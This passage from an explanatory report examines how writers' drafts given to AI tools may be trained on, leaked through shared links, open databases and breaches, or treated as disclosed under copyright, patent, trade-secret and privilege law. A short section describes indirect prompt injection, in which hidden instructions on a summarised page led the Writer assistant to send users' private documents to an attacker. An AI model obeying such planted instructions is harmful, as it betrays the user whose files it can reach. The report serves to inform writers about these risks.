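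Thom's case that OpenAI trained on his chats is stronger than Buckmaster's in one respect. He has acknowledged that he did not opt out until 29 June 2026, so OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on his earlier chats. This doesn't establish that it did, or that the chats contributed anything not already in his published papers. Thom argues that only OpenAI has the records to settle this, and that it should disclose them if it denies using private research.

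### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Biologists raised a similar complaint against Anthropic. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

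Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the overlap could have happened without a leaked draft, because specialists know which enzyme families look promising and would probably steer a search toward areas where other specialists are already working.

Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

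If the statement about training covers every Claude model, it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which permit training on chats unless the user opts out. The statement could still be true, because the terms don't prove that Anthropic trained on any chats. Anthropic may not have used them for the particular model that ran the search, or it may have meant only that it trains on de-identified transcripts rather than raw ones. The distinction between raw and de-identified transcripts matters to the Copenhagen team, because removing their names would have left the enzymes in the text.

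Whether the team's chats could have been used for training also depends on the type of account. Chats on a university contract should have been excluded by default. On a personal account, opting out would not have fully covered chats flagged by a safety check, and questions about enzymes that cut DNA could plausibly trigger a check for dangerous biology.

The claim about access covers only one team, and approved safety reviewers elsewhere in the company can open some conversations. Even so, it addresses the most obvious worry, that the people who ran the search had read the rival group's notes.

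### Rumour

A rumour is the only one of the three routes that anyone has admitted to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company made its attempt because people online were claiming that Anthropic's models had solved a prize problem. Buckmaster heard the rumour from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in the UK.

Much of the rumour was wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to trace it, and every version he found led back to someone at OpenAI. None of those people could name a source outside the company. He later learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved both the Navier–Stokes and Hodge conjectures true. The pair had done neither, and the OpenAI agents eventually showed that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down, the opposite of the rumoured result. If OpenAI's researchers heard the original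 version, its mathematical content was useless to them, but they could have learned from it that an AI model could now solve a problem of this difficulty.

That news can change a company's calculation. Let p be the chance that a search succeeds, V what success is worth to the company and C the cost of the search. The search pays if

p × V > C

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison reckoned that all the text the agents produced, about 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or about $6.5 million. If a company valued the publicity at $50 million, it would need a 13% chance of success to justify the expense. Few people would have given a 90-year-old problem such odds on an ordinary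 day. A believable report that a competitor's model had just solved it could push the estimate well past 13%, even if the report contained no mathematics at all. (OpenAI had a second reason for optimism, a sharp improvement in its own new model.)

Willison (2026) compares this with computer security, where attackers can now set agents to find a software flaw once they hear that one exists. Willison also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour can set off a massive AI effort. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter that week about AI companies racing to solve famous problems. Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, describes the same fear that researchers will become secretive, since a company that sees a useful path to a discovery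 can spend tens of millions of dollars to get there before the people who found the path.

No privacy setting prevents leaks by word of mouth. Even if Buckmaster and Alpöge had run every model on their own computers, a colleague's remark at lunch would still have been enough to alert others. Researchers can protect themselves by telling fewer people or publishing sooner. The pair lost their head start partly because they spent three weeks trying to make the proof readable.

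Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, called the suggestion that OpenAI had trained on the pair's chats unfair, but wrote that the company had its AI pursue a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work. If so, the rumours carried mathematics as well as news that a solution existed, which would make the leak far more serious. OpenAI's account contradicts him, and he gave no source in the post.

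### Records that could settle the question

The access log is the best record for checking whether employees looked up the two men's conversations. OpenAI says it logs every instance of staff access to user content, so the log would show who opened the conversations and when. A separate check of the agents' messages and commands, which include 4.9 million messages across all the problems, would show whether any agent had reached stored user data. The company's assurances alone are weaker evidence, because its monitoring systems had failed to catch an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

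The evidence on the rumour is OpenAI's internal messages from around 1 September and the prompts its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI offered to show the pair all the prompts, which matter more than usual because people steered the search. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares his team to a bumblebee carrying information between groups of agents. Bubeck says the team lacked the expertise in fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Dated prompts would show whether a hint about the method came from a person or from the agents' own results.

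Training is much harder to reconstruct. OpenAI would need a list of the data that went into each version of the model, with the dates it collected them. It could then search for distinctive sentences from the drafts, which Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply from their saved copies. OpenAI's promise not to re-identify such data is an obstacle, but a court order would override it.

Searching for sentences from a draft could also miss the draft's most valuable use. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, wrote that week that turning users' sessions into exercises for a model carries little risk of word-for-word repetition but can still extract a customer's intellectual property. Anyone trying to trace an exercise back to a chat later could do so only if the company had recorded which chat it came from and kept that record after de-identification.

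If the company found the drafts in its training data, that would show it had used them, but not whether they had affected the proof. The direct test is to retrain the same model without the drafts and see whether it still solves the problem. The testers would first have to identify everything derived from the drafts, which was the original difficulty. They would also have to reproduce several models, because OpenAI switched to a newer version during the search and used Codex to combine the agents' ideas. Finally, they would need to give the agents a copy of the internet from before 7 September, since the pair's Euler proof is now public.

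Even then, one run would be weak evidence, since agents given the same problem twice can take different routes. If they would succeed half the time with the drafts in the training data and 30% of the time without them, the company would need a little over 90 runs with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At $6.5 million a run, the searches would cost more than $1 billion, not including the cost of training the second model.

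## How drafts have leaked

A leak is an exposure of a user's text that the user did not intend and the provider's stated policy did not allow. This definition excludes several things a writer may dislike just as much. OpenAI's deletion promise always made an exception for legal orders, so the chats it produced for The New York Times's lawyers did not leak. A chat also does not leak when a reviewer reads it under the provider's published rules, or when a company trains on the text of someone who never opted out. Leaks are easier to document than training because they often leave something an outsider can find, such as a search result or an unlocked database.

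### Shared links

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation, including any chapter the user pasted in, to its own web page. Anyone with the address can open the page. The address is too long to guess, but a search engine that finds it can list the page in its results.

In 2025 ChatGPT also had a checkbox that let search engines list a shared chat. OpenAI removed it on 31 July after growing complaints about privacy, according to Morris's *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025). Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" and stressed that users had to tick the box themselves. By that account it was barely a leak, but Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google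 anymore* reports that OpenAI's website had apparently once told users that shared links were not designed to appear in search results, and Stuckey conceded that people could turn the feature on by accident.

The listed chats included evaluations of job applicants and proprietary software code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*. Fortune (2025) reported more than 4,500 listed chats, but a year later it reported almost 100,000. OpenAI worked with search engines to remove the pages.

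Three weeks after OpenAI's retreat, Forbes (2025) reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button made every shared chat available to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo without warning users, so this was a leak.

In July 2026 Reddit users found that a certain Google search brought up shared Claude chats. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counts at least 200 of them. One Claude user had asked for a draft blog post on cloud security and included details of a corporate project, according to InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

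Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats, and that nobody can discover the links unless people share them. That suggests users, or anyone they sent the links to, had posted them on public pages. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) compares the episode with one in 2025, when people using Meta's AI app misread a disclaimer and posted their chats to a public feed. But Claude's share button warned only that anyone with the link could view the chat, and did not mention search engines. A website can also mark its pages so that search engines leave them out.

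The Claude chats soon disappeared from Google's results, but Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, found that many of the pages stayed online for anyone who already had the address. Other people had saved copies by then, and InternetUA could not establish whether Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo had removed the chats from their results.

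### Open databases and break-ins

Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes questions to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, kept each user's complete chat history in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. The app's Firebase settings let almost anyone register as an approved user and read the stored files, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Because the chats were exposed through the app's own storage, security on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers did not protect them.

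An independent researcher known as Harry reported the Firebase misconfiguration in Chat & Ask AI on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed it within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* adds that 103 of 200 apps had the same flaw, and that nobody knows whether others copied the data first.

Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, left a server of live logs open. Researchers found it on 22 April 2025, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it since mid-February, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. Strangers may therefore have been able to read users' prompts for about nine weeks. In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a platform that offers access to many companies' models. The files included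 private chats and business documents, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) says that nobody has confirmed any malicious access.

The breach at KomikoAI, a site that generates comics, matters more to storytellers than its size suggests. According to Have I Been Pwned's *KomikoAI Data Breach* (2026), the stolen data link individual prompts to email addresses, so anyone who has the data can look up what a particular person was creating.

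Attackers can also reach drafts by impersonating a logged-in user. In 2018 Tavis Ormandy, a Google security researcher, found that Grammarly's browser extension exposed users' login tokens to any website they visited. A site could have used a token to open that user's documents, according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly Bug Let Snoops Read What You Wrote, Typos and All*. Grammarly fixed the bug within days.

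In June 2026 an attacker planted code in the public changelog of Typefully, an app for drafting social media posts, and took over the sessions of people who viewed it. Typefully noticed after 20 minutes and logged everyone out within the next hour. The company saw the attacker reading names and email addresses, and reported no theft of drafts (Typefully, 2026).

Drafts can also leak from a subprocessor that the writer has never heard of. Notion, an app for notes and documents, sent some AI chats to Fireworks AI, a company that sorted them by type so that customers could see how their organisations used AI. On 6 November 2026 Fireworks told Notion that intruders may have reached customer data, and Notion found its own transcripts among that data. Notion stresses that the chats weren't labelled with a writer or workspace, but a pasted plot would still be readable, as with de-identified training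 data. Notion cut its connections to Fireworks, switched off the feature and let affected customers retrieve the transcripts.

| Service and date | What outsiders could read | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyro AI, April 2025 | Live logs, including prompts | 116 gigabytes | Daily Security Review |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | Complete chat histories | 300 million messages, over 25 million users | 404 Media |
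| KomikoAI, February 2026 | Prompts, posts, names, email addresses | 1.1 million accounts | Have I Been Pwned |
| Typefully, June 2026 | Account details | 153 users | Typefully |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | Chats and business documents | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Tech Times UK |
| Notion, November 2026 | Unlabelled AI chats | Under 1% of workspaces | Notion |

Writers who run a model on their own computer don't send drafts to any of these companies, but they can leak them by opening the machine to the internet by mistake. In March 2025 researchers at the security firm UpGuard found around 400 exposed AI systems, 117 of which were leaking prompts, according to Wired's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025). UpGuard (2025) studied the program llama.cpp and judged its overall risk to be low because few such servers exist. *Unveiling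 the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) lists 4,234 llama.cpp servers that a search engine for internet-connected machines could find in April 2025, though a server can be reachable without leaking anything.

### Samsung's engineers

*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Samsung found three cases of engineers in its Device Solutions division putting sensitive company information into ChatGPT. One employee reportedly pasted in confidential source code to fix a faulty database. Another submitted an entire meeting to generate minutes, according to Fortune (2023).

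Samsung then banned such tools on company devices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023), the company feared that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. Samsung later called the ban temporary and was reportedly building its own tools.

The Samsung engineers meant to send the text, and OpenAI received it as its terms allowed, though headlines called this a leak. Samsung owned the secrets and hadn't agreed to share them. An author is in the same position when an editor pastes their manuscript into a chatbot without asking.

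### Assistants with access to files

An assistant that reads web pages or documents may follow instructions that someone has hidden in them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In 2023 researchers demonstrated it on Writer, an AI writing platform for businesses. If a user asked the assistant to summarise a page containing hidden instructions, the assistant could send material from the user's private documents to an attacker (Willison, 2023, *15th December 2023*). A novelist who asks an agent to do research online while it has access to their drafts runs the same kind of risk.

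Writer had a different problem in July 2026. According to the security company Aviatrix, a flaw in its preview feature could have let an attacker take over the session of someone in another organisation and access that person's chats and documents. Both cases concern what an attacker could have done, which is weaker evidence of harm than a copy of someone's text in circulation.

### AI Dungeon

The clearest early case involving creative writing is AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. Its maker, Latitude, paid OpenAI for access to the model, much as fiction apps do now.

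On 18 April 2021 a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps discovered that voting on a private story in AI Dungeon could make the server return the story's full text. AI Dungeon numbered stories in order, so a program could start at 1 and count upwards. Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a copy of the researcher's report, describes about 1,000 requests a minute with nothing to stop them. At one story per request, copying all of the roughly 50 million stories would have taken about five weeks.

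The researcher stopped after collecting 343,000 stories, published only short phrases that appeared in at least ten of them, and deleted the rest. By the researcher's count, 31.4% of the stories analysed were sexually explicit, so a thief could have used them for blackmail. The researcher had found and reported the same flaw once before, but it had come back.

Latitude promptly fixed the flaw in AI Dungeon's API but admits that it took too long to tell players. It also disabled the faulty functions and commissioned an outside security assessment, according to Gizmodo Australia. AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* says that, to Latitude's knowledge, only the researcher used the flaw. It dates the access to 15–19 April, but the researcher describes spending a few hours on 18 and 19 April collecting stories written since the 15th. Latitude may have mistaken the dates of the stories for the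 dates of the access.

On 27 April, before players knew about the flaw, Latitude switched on a filter for sexual content involving minors. Its developers read the stories that the filter flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might also read the player's other stories. The filter made obvious mistakes. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and another in which a player could not hug her children goodbye. In a Wired article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a player called Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, said the community felt betrayed.

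Reading flagged stories became Latitude's stated policy when it announced the practice, but players had written their earlier stories believing that nobody would read them. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it ended the manual checks in August 2021 and that OpenAI's content policy had required them. Latitude later promised never to moderate unpublished single-player stories.

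On 27 May 2021 Latitude, the company behind the game AI Dungeon, learned that someone had posted around 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to a worker at Taskup, a firm working for the company that labelled data for OpenAI. To help train its systems to detect sexual content involving children, OpenAI had sent the labelling company AI Dungeon text "without our knowledge or permission", according to Latitude. After the leak, OpenAI stopped sending samples to that company. Latitude delayed telling players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve what it said.

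In August 2022, intruders got into the storage of Latitude, the company that makes AI Dungeon, and opened an old backup of text sent to the model. According to AI Dungeon's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, the backup covered 54 minutes of play on one afternoon eight months earlier. The intruders told Latitude they had deleted the text. Latitude then removed the backups and began storing such text only for players who opted in.

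### Novels, scripts and proposals

No novel, script, book proposal or grant application is known to have reached the public through an AI tool. The 4chan excerpts come closest, but they were fragments of game stories that their authors probably never meant to sell.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no manuscripts have leaked. Harry examined a sample of 60,000 of Chat & Ask AI's 25 million users. If 100 of those 25 million had each stored an unpublished novel there, a random sample of that size would have missed all of them about 79% of the time. Even if the sample had included one, a researcher looking for security flaws would have had little reason to recognise it as a book.

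### Which settings would have helped

Opting out of training, the setting that gets the most attention, would probably not have prevented any of these leaks. The writer of a shared chat could have avoided exposure by sending a colleague a separate document, or limited it by deleting the link afterwards. A KomikoAI user with an email address used only for that site would have been harder to identify. Deleting old projects reduces what an intruder can find, but only if the company also clears its backups, which Latitude had not done.

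Most of the exposed databases belonged to app makers, and users had no setting that could have secured them. The same mistakes keep happening. AI Dungeon's flaw came back after a fix, and shared chats from three companies appeared in search results within a year. Writers can protect a draft better by choosing a tool that sends it through fewer companies than by adjusting the settings of a tool that sends it through many.

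### Why nobody knows the rate

We can't estimate how often drafts leak because we don't know how many people submit or how many leak. Even the best-documented cases have uncertain totals. For Chat & Ask AI, OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports 406 million records from more than 18 million users, which is more records and fewer people than Harry counted. It also reports that 196 of 198 apps examined by the security group CovertLabs had leaked data, compared with Hackread's 103 of 200. Researchers looking for leaky apps may examine the likeliest ones first, so neither proportion can be applied to AI tools in general.

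Many leaks probably never become public. Privacy laws generally require companies to report breaches of personal data, but an anonymous chapter may contain none, and people who steal drafts rarely reveal the theft.

To look for unreported leaks, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and working login details that existed nowhere else. Third parties opened the addresses and used the logins, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported break-ins at providers and found that some companies on marketplaces that pass prompts to outside model hosts had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation.

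An automatic scanner could open a planted address, but it's hard to think of an innocent reason to use someone else's login. Still, the test detects only people who want what the researchers planted, so someone who read an entire thriller in a leaked prompt would leave no trace.

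## Whether giving a draft to an AI tool counts as disclosure in law

The law defines disclosure differently for different purposes, so a text can be unpublished under copyright law but already too widely shared for a patent on what it describes. Barcott treated disclosure as a single event when he wrote that an author who gives a novel to a chatbot has "effectively published" it.

Suppose a ghostwriter is writing an optical engineer's memoir. Chapter seven describes a lens coating that the engineer has invented but not yet patented, and gives its baking temperature, which her company keeps secret. The ghostwriter, who has signed a confidentiality agreement, pastes the chapter into a consumer chatbot with default settings and asks it to tighten the opening, but nobody at the chatbot company reads the chapter.

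| Field | What the law asks | Chapter seven | Who has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Did copies go to the public? | Unpublished, but the paste may infringe | Statute and older cases, none about chatbots |
| Patents | Could the public have got the invention? | Uncertain, and riskier in Europe | Lawyers' opinion only |
| Trade secrets | Did the owner take reasonable measures? | Probably still secret | One US trial court, under appeal in May 2026 |
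| Legal privilege | Was it a confidential talk with a lawyer? | Never privileged | US trial judges, who disagree |
| Contract and confidence | Did the ghostwriter break a promise? | Probably | The agreement's wording, plus remarks by judges |

### Copyright

In US copyright law, publication means distributing copies to the public by sale, other transfer of ownership, rental, lease or lending, or offering copies to a group of people who will distribute them further. The chapter is still unpublished because the ghostwriter gave a copy to one company, to answer a question, and one company isn't the public. British law also counts making a work available to the public through an electronic retrieval system as publication, but the public can't retrieve a private chat. A shared chat that Google has listed is a harder case, because US courts have disagreed about whether putting a work online publishes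 it.

Pasting a draft into an AI tool can infringe copyright even if nothing is published. Only the copyright owner may make or authorise copies, and a copy counts if it lasts more than a moment. A chat stored until someone deletes it meets that test. Ghostwriters usually sign their copyright over to the client, and one who has done so copies someone else's work by pasting in the draft, just as an agent does by pasting in a novelist's chapter.

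The ghostwriter could reply that the engineer gave implied permission. Anyone hired to work on a text has to copy it into emails and backups, and if the agreement doesn't mention chatbots, the ghostwriter could argue that they are just another tool for the job. Another possible defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. A private copy made for editing hardly affects the book's sales, which helps the ghostwriter, but the chapter's unpublished status counts against them.

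The leading case on unpublished work is Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), which involved a leaked manuscript of President Gerald Ford's memoir. Time magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to run an excerpt just before the book came out. The Nation, a political magazine, obtained the manuscript and ran a story containing at least 300 words of Ford's prose. Time then cancelled its excerpt and refused to pay the second half of the fee. The Supreme Court rejected The Nation's fair-use defence and gave great weight to the author's right to decide on first publication. In 1992, Congress amended the law to say that using an unpublished work can still be fair use.

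Unlike The Nation, which published Ford's words, the ghostwriter showed the engineer's words to no one. The engineer can still decide when and where the chapter first appears, so a court would probably see little harm in the copy.

Suing would be hard anyway. Owners of US works must register their copyright before they can sue, and in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a ChatGPT user's copyright claim because she had not registered her work. An author who registers only after the copying began also can't claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. Few authors register drafts. Without statutory damages, the engineer would have to prove that an unread copy caused her a loss, and it probably caused none.

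### Patents

In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that was already "in public use, on sale, or otherwise available to the public". Smart & Biggar, a Canadian intellectual-property firm, finds no clear guidance from courts or legislatures on whether describing an invention to a language model makes it available to the public. Lawyers' views on chatbots and patents are therefore opinions based on older cases.

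In Egbert v. Lippmann (1881), the Supreme Court held that an inventor had put his corset springs into public use by giving a pair to a woman without asking her to keep them secret, even though nobody else could see them. In Moleculon v. CBS (1986), an inventor had shown a puzzle resembling the Rubik's Cube to a few friends and his boss, but he kept his patent because he had kept control of the puzzle. Three patent lawyers, Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026), take from such cases in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* that the recipient's duty of secrecy is what matters. A relationship can imply this duty without a written promise. The lawyers see no such duty in the terms of consumer chatbots, which let the company keep the text and reuse it for training.

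That would put the chatbot company in the position of the woman with the corset, except that she used the invention and the company only received a description of it. For descriptions, US courts usually ask whether interested people could have found the document with reasonable diligence. In a 2004 case, In re Klopfenstein, posters displayed at two conferences for about three days in all were accessible enough to defeat a patent application.

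The argument from the missing duty of secrecy is stronger than the suggestion by Golan and colleagues that an invention absorbed into a model might also be findable in this sense. They note that the US patent office has used an AI tool to pick out relevant earlier work. But a tool that searches a collection of documents can return the document, whereas a model that has seen a chapter once will probably never repeat it, and nobody can look the chapter up in the weights.

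If pasting counts, the engineer needs to know the date of disclosure. A court could choose the day of the paste or the day the chatbot first passed the idea to another user, which would be almost impossible to establish. The one-year US grace period also covers disclosures by someone who got the invention from the inventor, so if the ghostwriter pasted the chapter on 1 March, an application filed before the following March would be safe whichever date the court chose.

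Canada allows the same twelve months, according to Smart & Biggar, while China allows six in limited circumstances, such as certain academic conferences. The European Patent Office excuses only unauthorised disclosures and displays at recognised exhibitions. The applicant must file within six months, and an unauthorised disclosure must be an "evident abuse" of the applicant. A ghostwriter's careless paste may not qualify. If the engineer had pasted the chapter herself, neither exception would apply, and her European patent would depend on whether a court regarded the chatbot company as a member of the public.

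Golan and colleagues recommend an enterprise or API service whose contract restricts training, though they warn that no court has tested whether this preserves novelty. Their better suggestion is to file a provisional application, an inexpensive US filing that sets an early filing date, before discussing the invention with an AI tool. A European application filed within the next twelve months can rely on the same date.

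### Trade secrets

The engineer's company may prefer never to patent the baking temperature, since a patent would reveal it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. These are usually passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements, and they don't have to make leaks impossible.

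Trinidad was the first decision to directly address whether sharing a trade secret with generative AI destroys its protection, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026). Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, claimed that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she developed in ChatGPT and turned them into products, including its Deep Research agent. The court dismissed the claim because she had described no measures to keep the frameworks secret and had disclosed them to OpenAI by using ChatGPT. It relied on the Supreme Court's rule in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that owners lose their right to a trade secret if they disclose it to someone with no duty to protect it.

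Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, and that the terms were a coercive contract she had no power to negotiate. The court considered both points irrelevant. Someone can own an idea and still have disclosed it, and secrecy depends on what the owner did to protect the idea, whether or not her agreement to the terms was enforceable.

The Trinidad ruling is weak authority for more careful users. Trinidad didn't allege that she had taken any precautions, and elsewhere in the case she relied on having published her work online, which would defeat most claims to secrecy. The court therefore didn't have to consider a user who had opted out of training, or a company with an enterprise contract. Her appeal was pending in May 2026, Golan and colleagues report. Still, the Monsanto rule makes the provider's terms central. An opt-out stops most training but doesn't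 oblige the company to keep the text secret, so it may be a reasonable measure and still not be enough. A business contract with a confidentiality clause does create that obligation.

The engineer is in a better position than Trinidad because she didn't paste anything into the chatbot. She had the ghostwriter sign an agreement, which is the sort of measure courts look for, and her competitors still don't know the temperature. If she had used the chatbot herself, the other side would cite the Trinidad case first.

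Trade secret law will seldom help novelists much. A plot twist may be worth money while it is secret, but the author plans to publish it.

### Heppner and the rulings that went the other way

Attorney–client privilege lets people refuse to reveal confidential conversations with their lawyers. Chapter seven was never privileged, because the ghostwriter wrote it for readers and no lawyer was involved. But judges have looked most closely in privilege disputes at how a chatbot's terms affect a user's confidentiality.

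Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him. Without his lawyers suggesting it, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, entered things they had told him, and later shared the results with them. When the FBI arrested him on fraud charges that November, agents took from his home about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that the prosecutors could read them.

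Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff thought the claim failed simply because Claude isn't a lawyer, but he also considered confidentiality. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, he wrote, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and could give them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and any privileged advice he had typed in lost its protection "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of legal advice. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, much as an accountant working for a lawyer can.

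Rakoff's reasoning from the policy is partly open to question, because he cited the February 2025 version, which dates from before Anthropic trained on consumer chats by default. The company's right to share data with third parties supports his reasoning better, but many online services reserve such a right. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees with the outcome but criticises Rakoff for making a defendant's right to prepare a defence depend on a company's terms of service.

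On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result in Warner v. Gilbarco. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Patti applied the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. They lose that protection if they let an opponent see the material or make that likely. According to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues*, Patti reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that he also argued that if uploading text forfeited protection, hardly any modern way of drafting would be safe.

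Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) followed Patti in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a discrimination case in Colorado. She accepted that chatbot companies collect users' text but did not think this ended all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google can technically access millions of people's email, yet nobody concludes that everyone with a Gmail account has given up confidentiality. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger with chatbots, because their makers design them to encourage people to share information.

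Two state courts then sided with Patti and Dominguez Braswell. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), New York judge Rhonda Fischer quashed a subpoena that would have required OpenAI to hand over a defendant's prompts, uploads and drafts. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge read the disputed ChatGPT conversations in private and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer who shares information with ChatGPT necessarily gives up work-product protection.

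These decisions contradict Heppner less than they seem to. All four concern work-product protection, which survives disclosure to an outsider who isn't the opponent, whereas attorney–client privilege can be lost by telling almost any outsider. Dominguez Braswell also distinguished Heppner as a criminal case about a man who had lawyers but acted without them. The decisions do conflict on whether someone who types into a consumer chatbot can reasonably expect privacy. All of these rulings come from trial judges, and none binds the others.

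That conflict is the part that matters for manuscripts, and even there privilege is only an analogy. Privilege decides whether a court can force people to reveal what they said, and judges read it narrowly because it keeps evidence out of trials. They have no such reason to read a ghostwriter's promise of confidentiality narrowly. Losing privilege also doesn't make a text public, since Heppner's reports went to prosecutors rather than to the public. And a court can order a novelist to produce a relevant draft even if it was never given to an AI tool.

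### Promises of secrecy

Whether the ghostwriter broke the agreement depends first on its wording. Many confidentiality agreements forbid disclosing the material to any third party without consent. The chatbot company is a third party and now has the chapter, and such a clause has no exception for text that nobody reads. Other agreements require only reasonable care, or allow the signer to use suppliers who owe matching duties of confidentiality. Under those agreements, a publisher's enterprise account might be acceptable where a personal one is not.

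The ghostwriter has a decent answer in Dominguez Braswell's point about Gmail. The chapter has probably also been through a commercial email service that stores it, and hardly anyone would call that a breach. A court that wanted to treat the chatbot differently could point to custom, since people who sign these agreements expect the other side to use email, or to the chatbot company's right to train on the text.

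The Morgan case comes closest to a ruling. An agreed court order barred the parties from disclosing each other's confidential information, and the plaintiff appeared to have put some into an AI tool. Dominguez Braswell said that sending such information to a provider that stores it "may violate" the order, without deciding that it had. She made the plaintiff name the tool and rewrote the order. Neither side may now upload confidential material unless the AI provider's contract bars the provider from training on it, bars disclosure except where the service requires it, and lets the user have the material deleted. She acknowledged that this ruled out most cheap or free chatbots. The same wording in an editor's or ghostwriter's agreement would settle most disputes over whether a draft could be put into an AI tool.

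English law also protects confidential information without a contract. Under Coco v A N Clark (1968), a claimant must show that the information was confidential, that the recipient got it in circumstances implying a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without authority. The third requirement is difficult for the engineer because the ghostwriter used the chapter to improve the engineer's book, which is what she was paying for. Judges have also left open whether she must show that the use harmed her.

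The Upper Tribunal made the bluntest judicial statement on this question in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British immigration case involving lawyers who had filed papers citing cases that didn't exist. It added that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. On this view, the ghostwriter is in breach as soon as they upload the chapter.

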